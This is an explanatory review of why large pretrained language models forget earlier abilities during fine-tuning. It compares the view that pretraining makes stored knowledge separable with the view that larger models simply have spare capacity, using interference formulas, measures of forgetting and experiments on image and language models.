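# Forgetting during fine-tuning of large pretrained language models

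## What forgetting is and two explanations of why it varies

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts a very large and varied body of text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and narrower dataset, such as medical questions or code in one programming language. The model usually improves on the new material but often gets worse at something else.

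Researchers use "forgetting" to mean any drop in performance on earlier data or tasks that later training causes, whether or not the model has lost the underlying knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), for example, models soon stopped using grammar rules that were missing from the fine-tuning data, but they kept the internal representations needed to interpret those rules for much longer.

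Some models forget far more than others after similar fine-tuning, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that pretraining organizes what a network has learned so that one item can change without altering others. Another is that large models have unused capacity, where new material is stored. Both explanations developed from work on networks with about a hundred units.

### Catastrophic interference in small networks

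In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums involving 1 until it made no mistakes, then trained it only on sums involving 2. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), who rebuilt the network in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that it had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. After one pass through the sums involving 2, it got 57% of the sums involving 1 right, and after two passes, 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy fell to 20% within the first five trials, 1% after five more, and 0% by the fifteenth.

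People forget less abruptly. In an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's collapse catastrophic interference. Roger Ratcliff soon reported it in networks of other sizes and types.

The finding fitted an existing theory of memory in such networks. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, had described a memory trace as a change in the strengths of the connections, with the traces of separate events stored on top of one another in the same connections. This is called superposed storage. Because the same weights hold many items, changing them to learn one item can disturb the others. The shared weights also let these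 networks generalise, since what a network learns about one item carries over to similar ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg give the example of a network that learns to pronounce written words. Training it on HAVE may spoil its pronunciation of GAVE, because the two words look alike but sound different.

McCloskey and Cohen coded digits in a way that made the problem worse. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of twelve, and consecutive digits shared two of the three. If the plus sign takes one unit, the inputs for 1+3 and 2+3 share six of their seven active units.

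Two later findings made forgetting look less severe. Hetherington and Seidenberg took a network that had been trained on the twos for 40 passes and retrained it on the ones, mixed with new sums involving 3. Its score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes, and it relearned them faster than it learned the threes, so the weights had kept some information that didn't show up in the test scores. French notes that later work found cases of deeper forgetting. Then in 1993 Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington pretrained networks on random samples from a highly structured domain and found that later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's workshop summary, reports Hetherington's explanation that a network with prior knowledge encodes new items with less overlap between them than an untrained network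 would.

Pretraining adds no units to a network, so extra capacity cannot explain that result, which remains the clearest precursor of the view that pretraining separates knowledge. But the new items came from the same domain as the pretraining data. Fine-tuning a language model on material unlike anything in its pretraining data is a harder case.

### How researchers measure forgetting

The most direct measure of forgetting is the rise in a model's loss on old text. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. In one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models until their loss on English reached 3.2 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.2), or about 4.1%. If fine-tuning then raises the loss to 3.3 nats, the typical probability falls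 to about 3.7%. The amount of pretraining needed to reverse a given rise depends on the loss the model started from, because each further improvement takes more pretraining than the last. Marek and colleagues therefore also convert the rise into an equivalent amount of pretraining. A figure of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts old text only as well as a model pretrained on 10% fewer tokens.

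Loss reflects even small shifts that do not change a model's answers. Users care more about the answers, so many papers report the drop in score on standard tests. *InstructReplay* (2026) averages the drop over five such tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. It counts a gain on any test as zero, so an improvement in programming cannot offset a decline in mathematics. However, random gains cannot offset random declines either, so a model that has lost nothing will tend to show a little forgetting.

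Whether fine-tuning appears to improve or harm a model can depend on the score used. In *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026), repeated fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on short textbook passages raised a measure of how closely its free-form answers matched reference answers from 0.292 to 0.506. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in the same field fell from 70.86% to 67.92%. Accuracy dropped by about four points even in machine learning, the largest subject in the training data. Some of the decline may have occurred because the model partly lost the habit of answering in the multiple-choice format, since the probability it assigned to the four permitted answer letters fell from 100% to between 85% and 91% across the repeated runs.

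An average score also hides how many answers a model lost and gained. If a model scores 80 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 70 after, it may have lost ten answers and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 15. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count losses and gains separately. They also correct for lucky guesses, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. They estimate the share of lucky answers before fine-tuning (a third of the 20% error rate, or 6.7%) and multiply it by the error rate afterwards (30%). This gives 2% of questions that would look forgotten by chance, so if the model lost ten answers in a hundred, eight remain after the correction. Their text puts the result at about 6%,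 which does not follow from their formula. The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after fine-tuning are independent.

Raw drops in accuracy are misleading when models start at different levels. Under the same assumption about guessing, a model with accuracy *a* on a four-option test answers a share (4*a* − 1)/3 of the questions correctly without guessing. Suppose a large model starts at 80% accuracy, a small one at 40%, and both drop by nine percentage points. That share falls from 73% to 61% for the large model, a loss of about one sixth, and from 20% to 8% for the small model, a loss of three fifths.

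Forgetting is also hard to compare between models that have learned different amounts, since a model whose weights never changed has forgotten nothing. *InstructReplay* always reports how many new facts a model learned alongside what it forgot. Marek and colleagues aim to train every model to the same loss on the new text and compare forgetting at that point, though some of their smaller or longer-trained models never reached the target when old behaviour was strongly protected.

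A fuller comparison uses many runs. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) plots accuracy on the new task against the change in general test scores for several training methods on two models, so the best results lie at the top right. The outer edge of such a plot is the learning-forgetting frontier, which shows the best retention of old abilities reachable at each level of new learning, over all the settings tried. A method can seem to forget less than its rivals only because it was run at a cautious setting, in which case it lies on the same frontier at a point with less new learning. The measured frontier also depends on which settings were tried, and a sweep that leaves out low learning rates can make a model seem more prone to forgetting than it is.

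### Interference in a linear memory

A memory consisting of a single weight matrix, W, is enough to show where interference comes from. Given an input vector x, the memory returns Wx. Everything it has learned is stored in W, so its storage is fully superposed.

Train it on one new pair, an input x_new with a target answer t. The error is e = t − Wx_new. For a squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds the matrix η e x_newᵀ to W. Multiplying this addition by some old input x_old gives the change in the old answer:

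change in the answer to x_old = η × e × (x_new · x_old)

If all inputs have length 1, the dot product of two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them. This measures their overlap, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of size 1, a step moves the answer to the new input by 0.1. If the old input has an overlap of 0.5 with the new one, its answer moves by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The old answer does not move if the overlap is 0, however large the error.

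Repeating the step until the memory gives the right answer to the new input moves that answer by 1 in total and the old answer by 0.5. If the old answer was correct, all of that 0.5 is forgetting. In this memory, the learning rate determines how many steps the training takes but doesn't affect how much forgetting results.

Early researchers knew about both factors. *Perspectives in Memory Research* lists interference, especially between related items, as a limitation of linear matrix memories. French observed that multilayer networks forget most when hidden-layer overlap is high and the error is large, which is the same product of overlap and error.

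Ren and Sutherland derived a version of the formula for modern language models in 2024, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out. After one small step on one example, the change in the model's log-probabilities on another input is approximately the product of the learning rate, the error, a measure of similarity, and a factor that keeps the probabilities summing to one. In the linear memory, the similarity is the dot product of the two inputs, but in a deep network it comes from dot products of gradients, so it measures how far training on the two examples changes the same weights in the same direction. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that this similarity was fairly stable during training in an experiment on images of handwritten digits, while the error term determined the size and direction of the change. For a model with billions of parameters, the matrices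 are too large to compute the full similarity directly.

The one-step formula does not extend to a whole fine-tuning run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For each fact, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. A model has forgotten a fact once its margin turns negative. A first-order model, like the formula above, predicted how small changes to the weights would alter the margins, with a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of forgetting that Su and Zhang based on it failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had checked. The linear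 memory explains why learning one thing disturbs another, but it cannot predict how much a long fine-tuning run will destroy.

Unrelated inputs rarely have an overlap of exactly zero. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along an axis, their dot product is one coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the overlap is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.1 when d is 100 and 0.01 when d is 10,000. Learning an unrelated pair does a tenth as much damage in the memory with 10,000 dimensions, even though its contents are no better arranged.

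The effect builds up as the memory learns more pairs. A hundred unrelated pairs push an old answer in random directions, and the pushes partly cancel, so together they move it about ten times as far as one pair does (the square root of 100). The total shift is about 0.1 at d = 10,000. At d = 100 it is about 1, as large as the error itself, and the old answer is lost. Damage in this memory therefore depends on the number of new pairs relative to the width.

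### Separable storage and spare capacity

Separable storage means that items lie in directions or parts of the network that overlap little, so that one can change without the others. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for single features, the concepts or patterns that a layer represents. It treats each feature as a direction in the layer's activity and uses a score called allocated capacity to measure how little the feature overlaps with others. The score is the fourth power of the feature's length divided by the sum of its squared dot products with every feature in the layer, including itself. A feature of length 1 that is orthogonal to all others scores 1. If its dot product with one other feature is 0.5 and it is orthogonal to the rest, it scores 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and any computation that uses it picks up noise from the other feature.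 In the paper's toy model, plain gradient descent leaves the old task's features unchanged when the new task activates none of them.

Spare capacity is the information a model could still store without overwriting what it already holds. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that modern language models can hold 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 6-million-parameter model they used in many of their experiments can hold at most 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, whereas the usual optimum for the training compute is 20 or fewer. That model should be nearly full, but nobody has measured the remaining capacity directly. Marek and colleagues infer it from model size, length of pretraining and loss.

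Spare room and low overlap are different properties, and in principle a network could have either without the other, but widening a layer changes both. If a layer holds as many random features as it has dimensions, each feature has an allocated capacity of about 0.5. If the layer is ten times wider and holds the same features, each has an allocated capacity of about 0.91. The wider layer has more room and less overlap, so finding that it forgets less doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

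The same thing happens in real language models. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters from scratch, mixing a rare artificial task into ordinary text. In the neurons that carried this task, they measured how much the gradient from all the other data overlapped with the task's direction. The overlap was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and indistinguishable from zero, with a spread of 0.02, in the 1-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's figure is noisy, but its spread also matters, because random overlap, whether positive or negative, disturbs what the model has just learned.

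Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to capacity. A wide enough network learns its common tasks almost completely, so its remaining errors on them are small and produce weak gradients. These gradients overwrite little of what the network has learned about a rare task before that task next appears. Size therefore affects both factors in the linear formula, the error and the overlap. These models were trained in a single run and not fine-tuned afterwards, so the result is evidence about interference in general and only indirectly about forgetting during fine-tuning.

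The two explanations differ in the role they give to pretraining. If pretraining teaches a network to keep what it learns separate, more pretraining should protect it from forgetting. If capacity is the deciding factor, more pretraining leaves less of it free. Comparing models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss also helps distinguish the explanations, because a larger model reaches a given loss on fewer tokens and so has more capacity but less pretraining. Training networks of different sizes on one task after another from random weights removes pretraining from the comparison.

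| Experiment | If pretraining makes storage separable | If spare capacity decides |
|---|---|---|
| Longer pretraining at a fixed size | Less forgetting | More forgetting, as the model fills up |
| Larger size at equal pretraining loss | No advantage for the larger model, perhaps a disadvantage | Less forgetting in the larger model |
| Larger models trained from scratch on successive tasks | Little benefit from size until the model has been pretrained | Less forgetting in the larger model, with no pretraining needed |

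The predictions in the first row can mislead because pretraining could both separate a network's contents and fill the network up. If forgetting rises with longer pretraining, filling has outweighed separation at that length, but some separation may still have occurred. Measuring overlap directly would help settle this, provided the result is compared with 1/√d for the same width rather than with zero, because wide networks have low overlap by chance. Only overlap below that chance level, between items the model handles together, would suggest that pretraining had separated them.

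## The case that pretraining stores knowledge more separately

The best evidence that pretraining makes a network store knowledge more separately comes from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) took networks pretrained to sort about 14 million images into 26,000 categories, then trained them on smaller tasks in sequence. The networks included ResNets, which pass small filters over an image in many successive layers, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

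The first task in the main experiment was to distinguish airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the second was to distinguish dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own output layer, so learning the second could harm the first only by changing the layers they shared. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task sequence, a small ResNet had lost close to 40%. The largest transformer also learned ten tasks in a row, with an average loss of 1.8% per task.

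Ramasesh and colleagues trained each network on the second task at several learning rates and recorded its accuracy on both tasks during training, which gave a learning-forgetting frontier for each size. The larger networks had better frontiers in both designs, so these differences don't come from a particular choice of settings.

### Networks with and without pretraining

Larger networks were also more accurate on the first task, and that alone might have protected them from forgetting. To check, Ramasesh and colleagues compared ResNets trained from random weights with pretrained ResNets, stopping the pretrained networks' training on the first task early so that both kinds reached the same accuracy. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot least. Among the networks trained from scratch, size made no clear difference.

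Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) had earlier found much the same for width in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained three kinds of image network from scratch, at widths spanning roughly a tenfold range of parameters. Wider networks did better on each task, but the percentage they lost on the first task hardly changed. If spare capacity were enough to prevent forgetting, larger networks should have forgotten less in both studies, even without pretraining.

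However, the control covers only ResNets, because a vision transformer trained from scratch never got above 75% on a five-way task, while the pretrained version passed 98%. The networks trained from scratch were also trained for 15,000 steps per task, compared with at most 500 for the pretrained ones.

A more serious problem is that comparing networks with equal accuracy on the first task does not equalize how much they had to learn for the second. Forgetting depends on the size of the error as well as on overlap, as the linear memory shows, and pretrained networks start with features that already suit these photographs. When Ramasesh and colleagues froze a pretrained ResNet101 (101 layers) and trained only a new output layer, it reached 93.7% accuracy on the first task. The same test gave 94.9% for the largest vision transformer but 76.8% for the smallest. The large pretrained networks could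 therefore learn new categories with little change to their shared layers, which would reduce forgetting even if they stored knowledge no more separately.

Results on photographs of house numbers partly answer this objection, because these images look little like the pretraining images. A ResNet101 reached only 38% accuracy on them when just a new output layer was trained, against 90% when the whole network was trained, so the shared layers had to change a good deal. Even so, doubling the number of parameters roughly halved the best average error over two digit tasks in ResNets and cut it by about a fifth in vision transformers. But average error depends on both how well a network learns the tasks and how much it forgets, so a larger network can lower it by being better at both tasks, without forgetting less.

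Longer pretraining also helped. Ramasesh and colleagues saved a vision transformer at five points between 50,000 and 250,000 pretraining steps and found that each later version had a better frontier. They saw no case, in either design, where more pretraining made forgetting worse. At their batch size of 4,096, the earliest version had already gone through the 14 million images about 15 times, and the last about 73 times. Because the later versions had only trained longer on the same images, this test is weak evidence on whether a network runs out of capacity as it takes in new material, as a language model does. A separate test varied the number of distinct images. More images also gave better results, though a sixteenth of the dataset was enough to hold the loss to about 3%. Later work on language models found that long pretraining can do harm.

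### Trace overlap

The 2020 study gave a reason to expect separation to prevent forgetting. In its mathematical model, the network's features are frozen after the first task, and only the final layer learns the second. That layer behaves like the linear memory, with the frozen features as its inputs, so the outputs for old images do not change if their features do not overlap with those of the new images.

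Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by varying the overlap. They trained a network to tell cars from planes and then cats from horses, and rotated the second task's features away from the first task's. Forgetting fell as the rotation increased. But high overlap does not guarantee forgetting, because a second task identical to the first causes none. In both the theoretical model and the experiments, forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar.

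The experiments also suggest how pretraining could reduce overlap. A network trained only to distinguish one kind of object from another forgot more when it was then trained on animals than when it was trained on other objects. Nothing in its first task had pushed it to represent animals and objects differently. A network that first learned two animals and two objects had to tell them apart, and later training on objects caused less forgetting of the animals. Adding a third "other" category of assorted images to the first task also reduced forgetting. Pretraining on 26,000 categories would be an extreme version of this, since the network must learn to distinguish so many kinds of images.

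In 2022, Ramasesh and colleagues measured the separation directly with a score called trace overlap. It uses the activations in the layer just before the output. If a and a′ stand for the activations of images in one class, and b and b′ for those in another, then

trace overlap = Σ(a · b)² / √[Σ(a · a′)² × Σ(b · b′)²]

where each sum runs over all pairs of images. The score is 0 if every image in one class is orthogonal to every image in the other. They computed it after training on the first task and averaged it over pairs of classes from different tasks. A ResNet101 trained from scratch scored 0.907 and a pretrained one scored 0.466. In pretrained networks of both designs the score fell with size, but in ResNets trained from scratch it showed no clear downward trend. Forgetting followed the same pattern, and Ramasesh and colleagues suggested that lower overlap was part of the reason.

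The deeper pretrained ResNets had lower scores, although they were no wider than the shallower ones. This trend therefore cannot be due to random directions overlapping less in wider layers.

Still, a score of 0.466 is far from full separation. If all images in a class had the same activation, trace overlap would equal the squared cosine of the angle between the two classes. Fully separate classes would be 90 degrees apart, while a score of 0.907 would mean an angle of about 18 degrees and 0.466 an angle of about 47. The score also includes any component that all images share, so it can fall because that component shrinks, even if the classes are arranged around it in the same way.

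### How far the image results reach

Trace overlap compares the classes of the two later tasks with each other, not with what the network learned in pretraining, which is the knowledge that fine-tuning a language model could erase. It also describes activations, whereas fine-tuning changes weights. Activations and weight changes are closely linked in the final layer, as the frozen-feature model shows, but weight changes in the layers below also depend on the error signals that reach them.

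In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Ramasesh and colleagues report testing the original skill of sorting images into 26,000 categories after fine-tuning on either ordinary photographs or house numbers. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, the dataset also used for the five-way tasks.

| Network | Accuracy after pretraining | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
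| Vision transformer, 5.7M parameters | 27.17% | 18.59% | 0.85% |
| Vision transformer, 86.7M | 47.65% | 43.00% | 30.22% |
| ResNet26, 14.0M | 37.87% | 12.33% | 0.01% |
| ResNet101, 42.5M | 43.17% | 16.80% | 0.15% |
| ResNet200, 62.6M | 44.59% | 20.80% | 0.27% |

The same kinds of network that moved between small tasks with little loss could lose nearly all of their pretrained skill. Size also helped here. The largest transformer kept 63% of its original accuracy after training on the house numbers, against 3% for the smallest. But ResNet101 kept almost none of its accuracy, although pretraining had separated its classes. Part of the drop may be due to a mismatch between the old output layer and the altered layers beneath it, so these figures do not prove that the knowledge itself was gone. They do show that low overlap between two new tasks does not guarantee low overlap between new tasks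 and old knowledge.

The paper's one experiment on language provides much weaker evidence. Ramasesh and colleagues trained language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters (excluding embeddings) on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on Wikipedia for 10,000, and measured how often they predicted the next token correctly. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text rose with model size. But larger models predict both kinds better anyway, and the experiment had no control with matched accuracy and no models trained from scratch. It also didn't measure trace overlap, so the paper extended its finding of separate storage from image networks to language models only by analogy.

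### Forgetting one feature at a time

Trace overlap treats a whole class as a unit. Masip and colleagues went down to single features and asked what a second task does to each one. In their toy model, an output is a weighted reading of many features that share a small number of dimensions. One training step on the new task changes the direction of feature i by

learning rate × average of (activity of feature i × error) × w

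where w is the direction along which the new task reads the layer. A feature that is silent during the new task does not move, which is the best case already described. A feature that is active while the model makes errors moves along w, whether or not the old task still needs it where it was.

Such movement can damage a feature in three ways, and only the first reduces separation. The feature can turn towards others, so that they overlap more. Its direction vector can get shorter, so that neighbouring features obscure it. Or it can remain perfectly readable while the next layer still responds to the old direction, in which case adjusting that layer restores what was lost.

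Masip and colleagues tested the derivation on a toy network that represented 80 features in 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in turn. Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks used different features. When the tasks shared all their features, the forgetting score was 0.21 if the features meant the same thing in each task and 0.33 if they meant the opposite. It was highest, at 0.36, if the old features were active but irrelevant to the new task, because nothing in the new training preserved them. Adding layers increased forgetting, whereas the deeper pretrained ResNets forgot less. The toy network had no pretraining, and its extra layers were linear.

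Masip and colleagues ran only one test on a practical network, a small six-layer vision transformer that learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes two at a time. To follow its features, they trained a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that finds a common set of features in several versions of a model. As accuracy on old tasks dropped, the features mostly faded, while the overlap between important features barely changed. When the researchers rebuilt the output layer to match the shifted features, accuracy recovered only for the first task. Overlap mattered more in a second version of the experiment, where all the tasks shared one output layer. None of these networks was a language model. The feature-level account therefore explains how separate storage would protect old knowledge, but it does not show whether pretraining produces such storage, and its main case study suggests that forgetting has a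 different cause, the fading of features.

### Measurements in language models

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure overlap between stored facts in real language models. They studied knowledge editing, which alters a single fact through a calculated change to a weight matrix. They derived that each edit also shifts every other stored fact by a fixed fraction of the edit's size. The fraction is the overlap between the internal representations of the two facts, after a rescaling that removes correlations common to the layer's inputs. Across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, most of these fractions were close to zero and a few were large. They were closer to zero in larger models, but larger models in these families are also wider, and chance overlap falls with width, so the trend could appear without any effect of pretraining.

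*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test during fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, that certain made-up places were in certain real countries. Some of the names were blends of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, and two further sets were in between. Before fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues measured how closely the model's representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities. Then they trained it on 10,000 new facts of each kind and tested it on facts it had known beforehand.

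| Made-up names | Overlap with real cities before fine-tuning (cosine) | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Blended names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Blended names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Blended names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Training on a million new facts led to a drop of 39 points with the blended names and no more than 4 with the random identifiers. The countries, the number of facts and the training were the same in both cases, so the names must account for the difference.

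Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple capacity limit, but the experiment may not have come close to the model's capacity. Choosing among about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so the answers to a million facts take less than 8 million bits. At the estimated 2 bits per parameter, this model could hold 3 billion bits. A million facts would strain its capacity only if pretraining had already filled almost all of it.

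The measured cosines also fit Kaplan and colleagues' theory less well than they appear to in the table. In their formula, forgetting increases with the number of new facts times the average squared overlap. That product is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers (a million times 0.45²) and at most 10,000 for 10,000 blended names. By the formula, the identifiers should have caused far more forgetting, but they caused less. Much of the 0.45 probably comes from a component that nearly all names share and that causes little interference. Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide to which names do more harm, and at a fixed number of facts it gets the order right.

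The experiment provides evidence both for and against the separation view. Overlap already present in the pretrained model predicted how much it would forget, as the view requires. But pretraining had also placed an invented city close to real ones, and the new facts caused forgetting there. Pretraining seems to group similar things together while keeping unlike things apart, which helps the model generalise but leaves it vulnerable to forgetting when new material resembles the old.

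Other researchers looked for separation in the weights. Any weight matrix can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix responds along them. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on science problems. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on general tests by 30 to 40 points at every size. When they confined each update to the weakest 1% of directions, the models learned the science at least as well. Larger models lost less general ability, and the loss was about 1% from 8 billion parameters upwards.

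Large pretrained models therefore do contain directions where new learning leaves old abilities nearly intact, but ordinary fine-tuning does not keep to them. In a small demonstration, Chavan and colleagues found that 98% of an unrestricted update fell outside the permitted directions. A random update would put roughly 99% of its change there because the permitted region is so small, so the figure is not evidence of a strong pull towards the directions that matter most. The result also does not favour separation over spare capacity, because weak directions that a model hardly uses could equally be called unused room. The weakest directions are not always safe either. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports that, with long training or high learning rates, fine-tuning in the weakest or strongest directions caused more forgetting than fine-tuning in the middle of the ranking.

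Two further results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each new item disturbs the old items nearest to it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a pretrained language model stopped recalling old facts after it learned new ones with unrelated answers. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored recall of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. The forgetting came from a shift common to all the new facts. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) measured the angle between the gradients of successive tasks during LoRA training and found more forgetting when the angle was larger. That contradicts the simplest account, in which more overlap between tasks causes more forgetting. It may still fit the 2020 finding that moderately similar tasks interfere most, if the tasks ranged from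 nearly identical to moderately similar.

None of these experiments tracks one language model through pretraining to see whether its knowledge becomes more separate. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest. It compares a model trained on some specialist data during pretraining with one trained on it only afterwards, then fine-tunes both on something else. In the paper's analysis, early exposure creates features dedicated to the specialist material. The later data do not vary along those features, so fine-tuning does not change them. Without early exposure, the model learns the specialist material by adjusting features it also uses for other things, and fine-tuning overwrites them. On this account, pretraining can make storage separable only for material it includes, and this protects the material only from later data that do not use the same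 features.

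## The case that larger models simply have more room

Larger models could forget less simply because they have more unused capacity, even if pretraining did nothing to organize what they know. Testing this explanation requires an estimate of how much information a model can store and a way to fill that capacity.

### How much a model can hold

The usual estimate of 2 to 4 bits per parameter combines measurements of two different things. The lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and calculated the least information a model must have stored to recall birth dates, employers and other details as accurately as it did. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of depths and widths.

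In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random token sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. A compression program that uses a model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits to store a sequence to which the model assigns probability p, so the drop in that length after training measures how much the model has memorized. The total rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.8 in 32-bit, so doubling the precision of the weights added little.

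At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 6 million parameters can hold 12 to 24 million bits. Morris and colleagues measured a model with 6.86 million parameters and found that it held 25 to 27 million bits, which is close to the top of the 2-to-4-bit range.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the data and the training, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two figures as the ends of a single range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 1 bit per parameter instead of 2 when each fact appeared 100 times in training. With the same number of exposures, adding seven junk tokens for every useful one cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20.

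A model can have spare capacity even after training on more information than it can store. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter trains on 120 million tokens. If its loss is 3.2 nats per token, or 4.6 bits, that text contains about 550 million bits that the model failed to predict, more than 20 times its capacity. The model has room only in the sense that training has not yet stored in its weights everything that would lower the loss. More training can fill that room, as further exposures raised the amount stored in the biography experiments.

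### Filling a small model

Marek and colleagues first pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, and it could not reach a low loss in both languages at once. They then took two English models of that size, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and fine-tuned both on Spanish.

To protect the models' English, they added a penalty to the training loss:

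total loss = loss on Spanish + λ × KL divergence on old text

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original model's. At each position it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the original probability and q the new one. If fine-tuning changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 nats. With λ set to 10, as in some of the experiments, the penalty is about 0.9 nats.

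The original model generated the old text before fine-tuning. This is a form of replay, which mixes old data or model-generated text into later training. Marek and colleagues found that generated text protected a model from forgetting about as well as real pretraining data.

With this protection, the model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by losing some English, and λ determined how much.

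The penalty makes this a better test of capacity than ordinary fine-tuning. Without it, a model may forget English even though other weights would serve both languages, because nothing in the training favours those weights. If the model still gets worse at English with the penalty, it more likely lacks the capacity for both languages.

However, the model with less pretraining was worse at English before fine-tuning, so it had less to forget. Marek and colleagues therefore ran two broader comparisons. In one, they pretrained the 6-million-parameter model for different lengths of time. In the other, they pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss on English. They fine-tuned each model with a range of values of λ, stopping when it reached a fixed loss on Spanish or after 100 passes through the data.

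Every model reached the Spanish target when the penalty was weak, but forgot a lot of English. When the penalty was strong, the small or heavily pretrained models kept more English but never reached the target. Models forgot more the longer they had been pretrained, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones at the same pretraining loss. Both results fit the spare-capacity explanation rather than the separation explanation.

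Neither comparison fully isolates capacity. Longer pretraining can also make a model's loss more sensitive to weight changes, which could explain the extra forgetting instead. A model that misses the target after 100 passes may be training slowly under a strong penalty rather than running out of capacity. The limit found with mixed English and Spanish makes a capacity shortage plausible at 6 million parameters, but it doesn't show how much of each model's capacity was in use.

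### How much of the loss replay prevents

In a third experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained models of many sizes on educational web pages and fine-tuned them on mathematical text to a fixed loss. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones again forgot less. Adding the penalty removed most of the forgetting, a much bigger effect than that of model size. The larger models still forgot slightly less, which suggests that capacity limits how far forgetting can be reduced.

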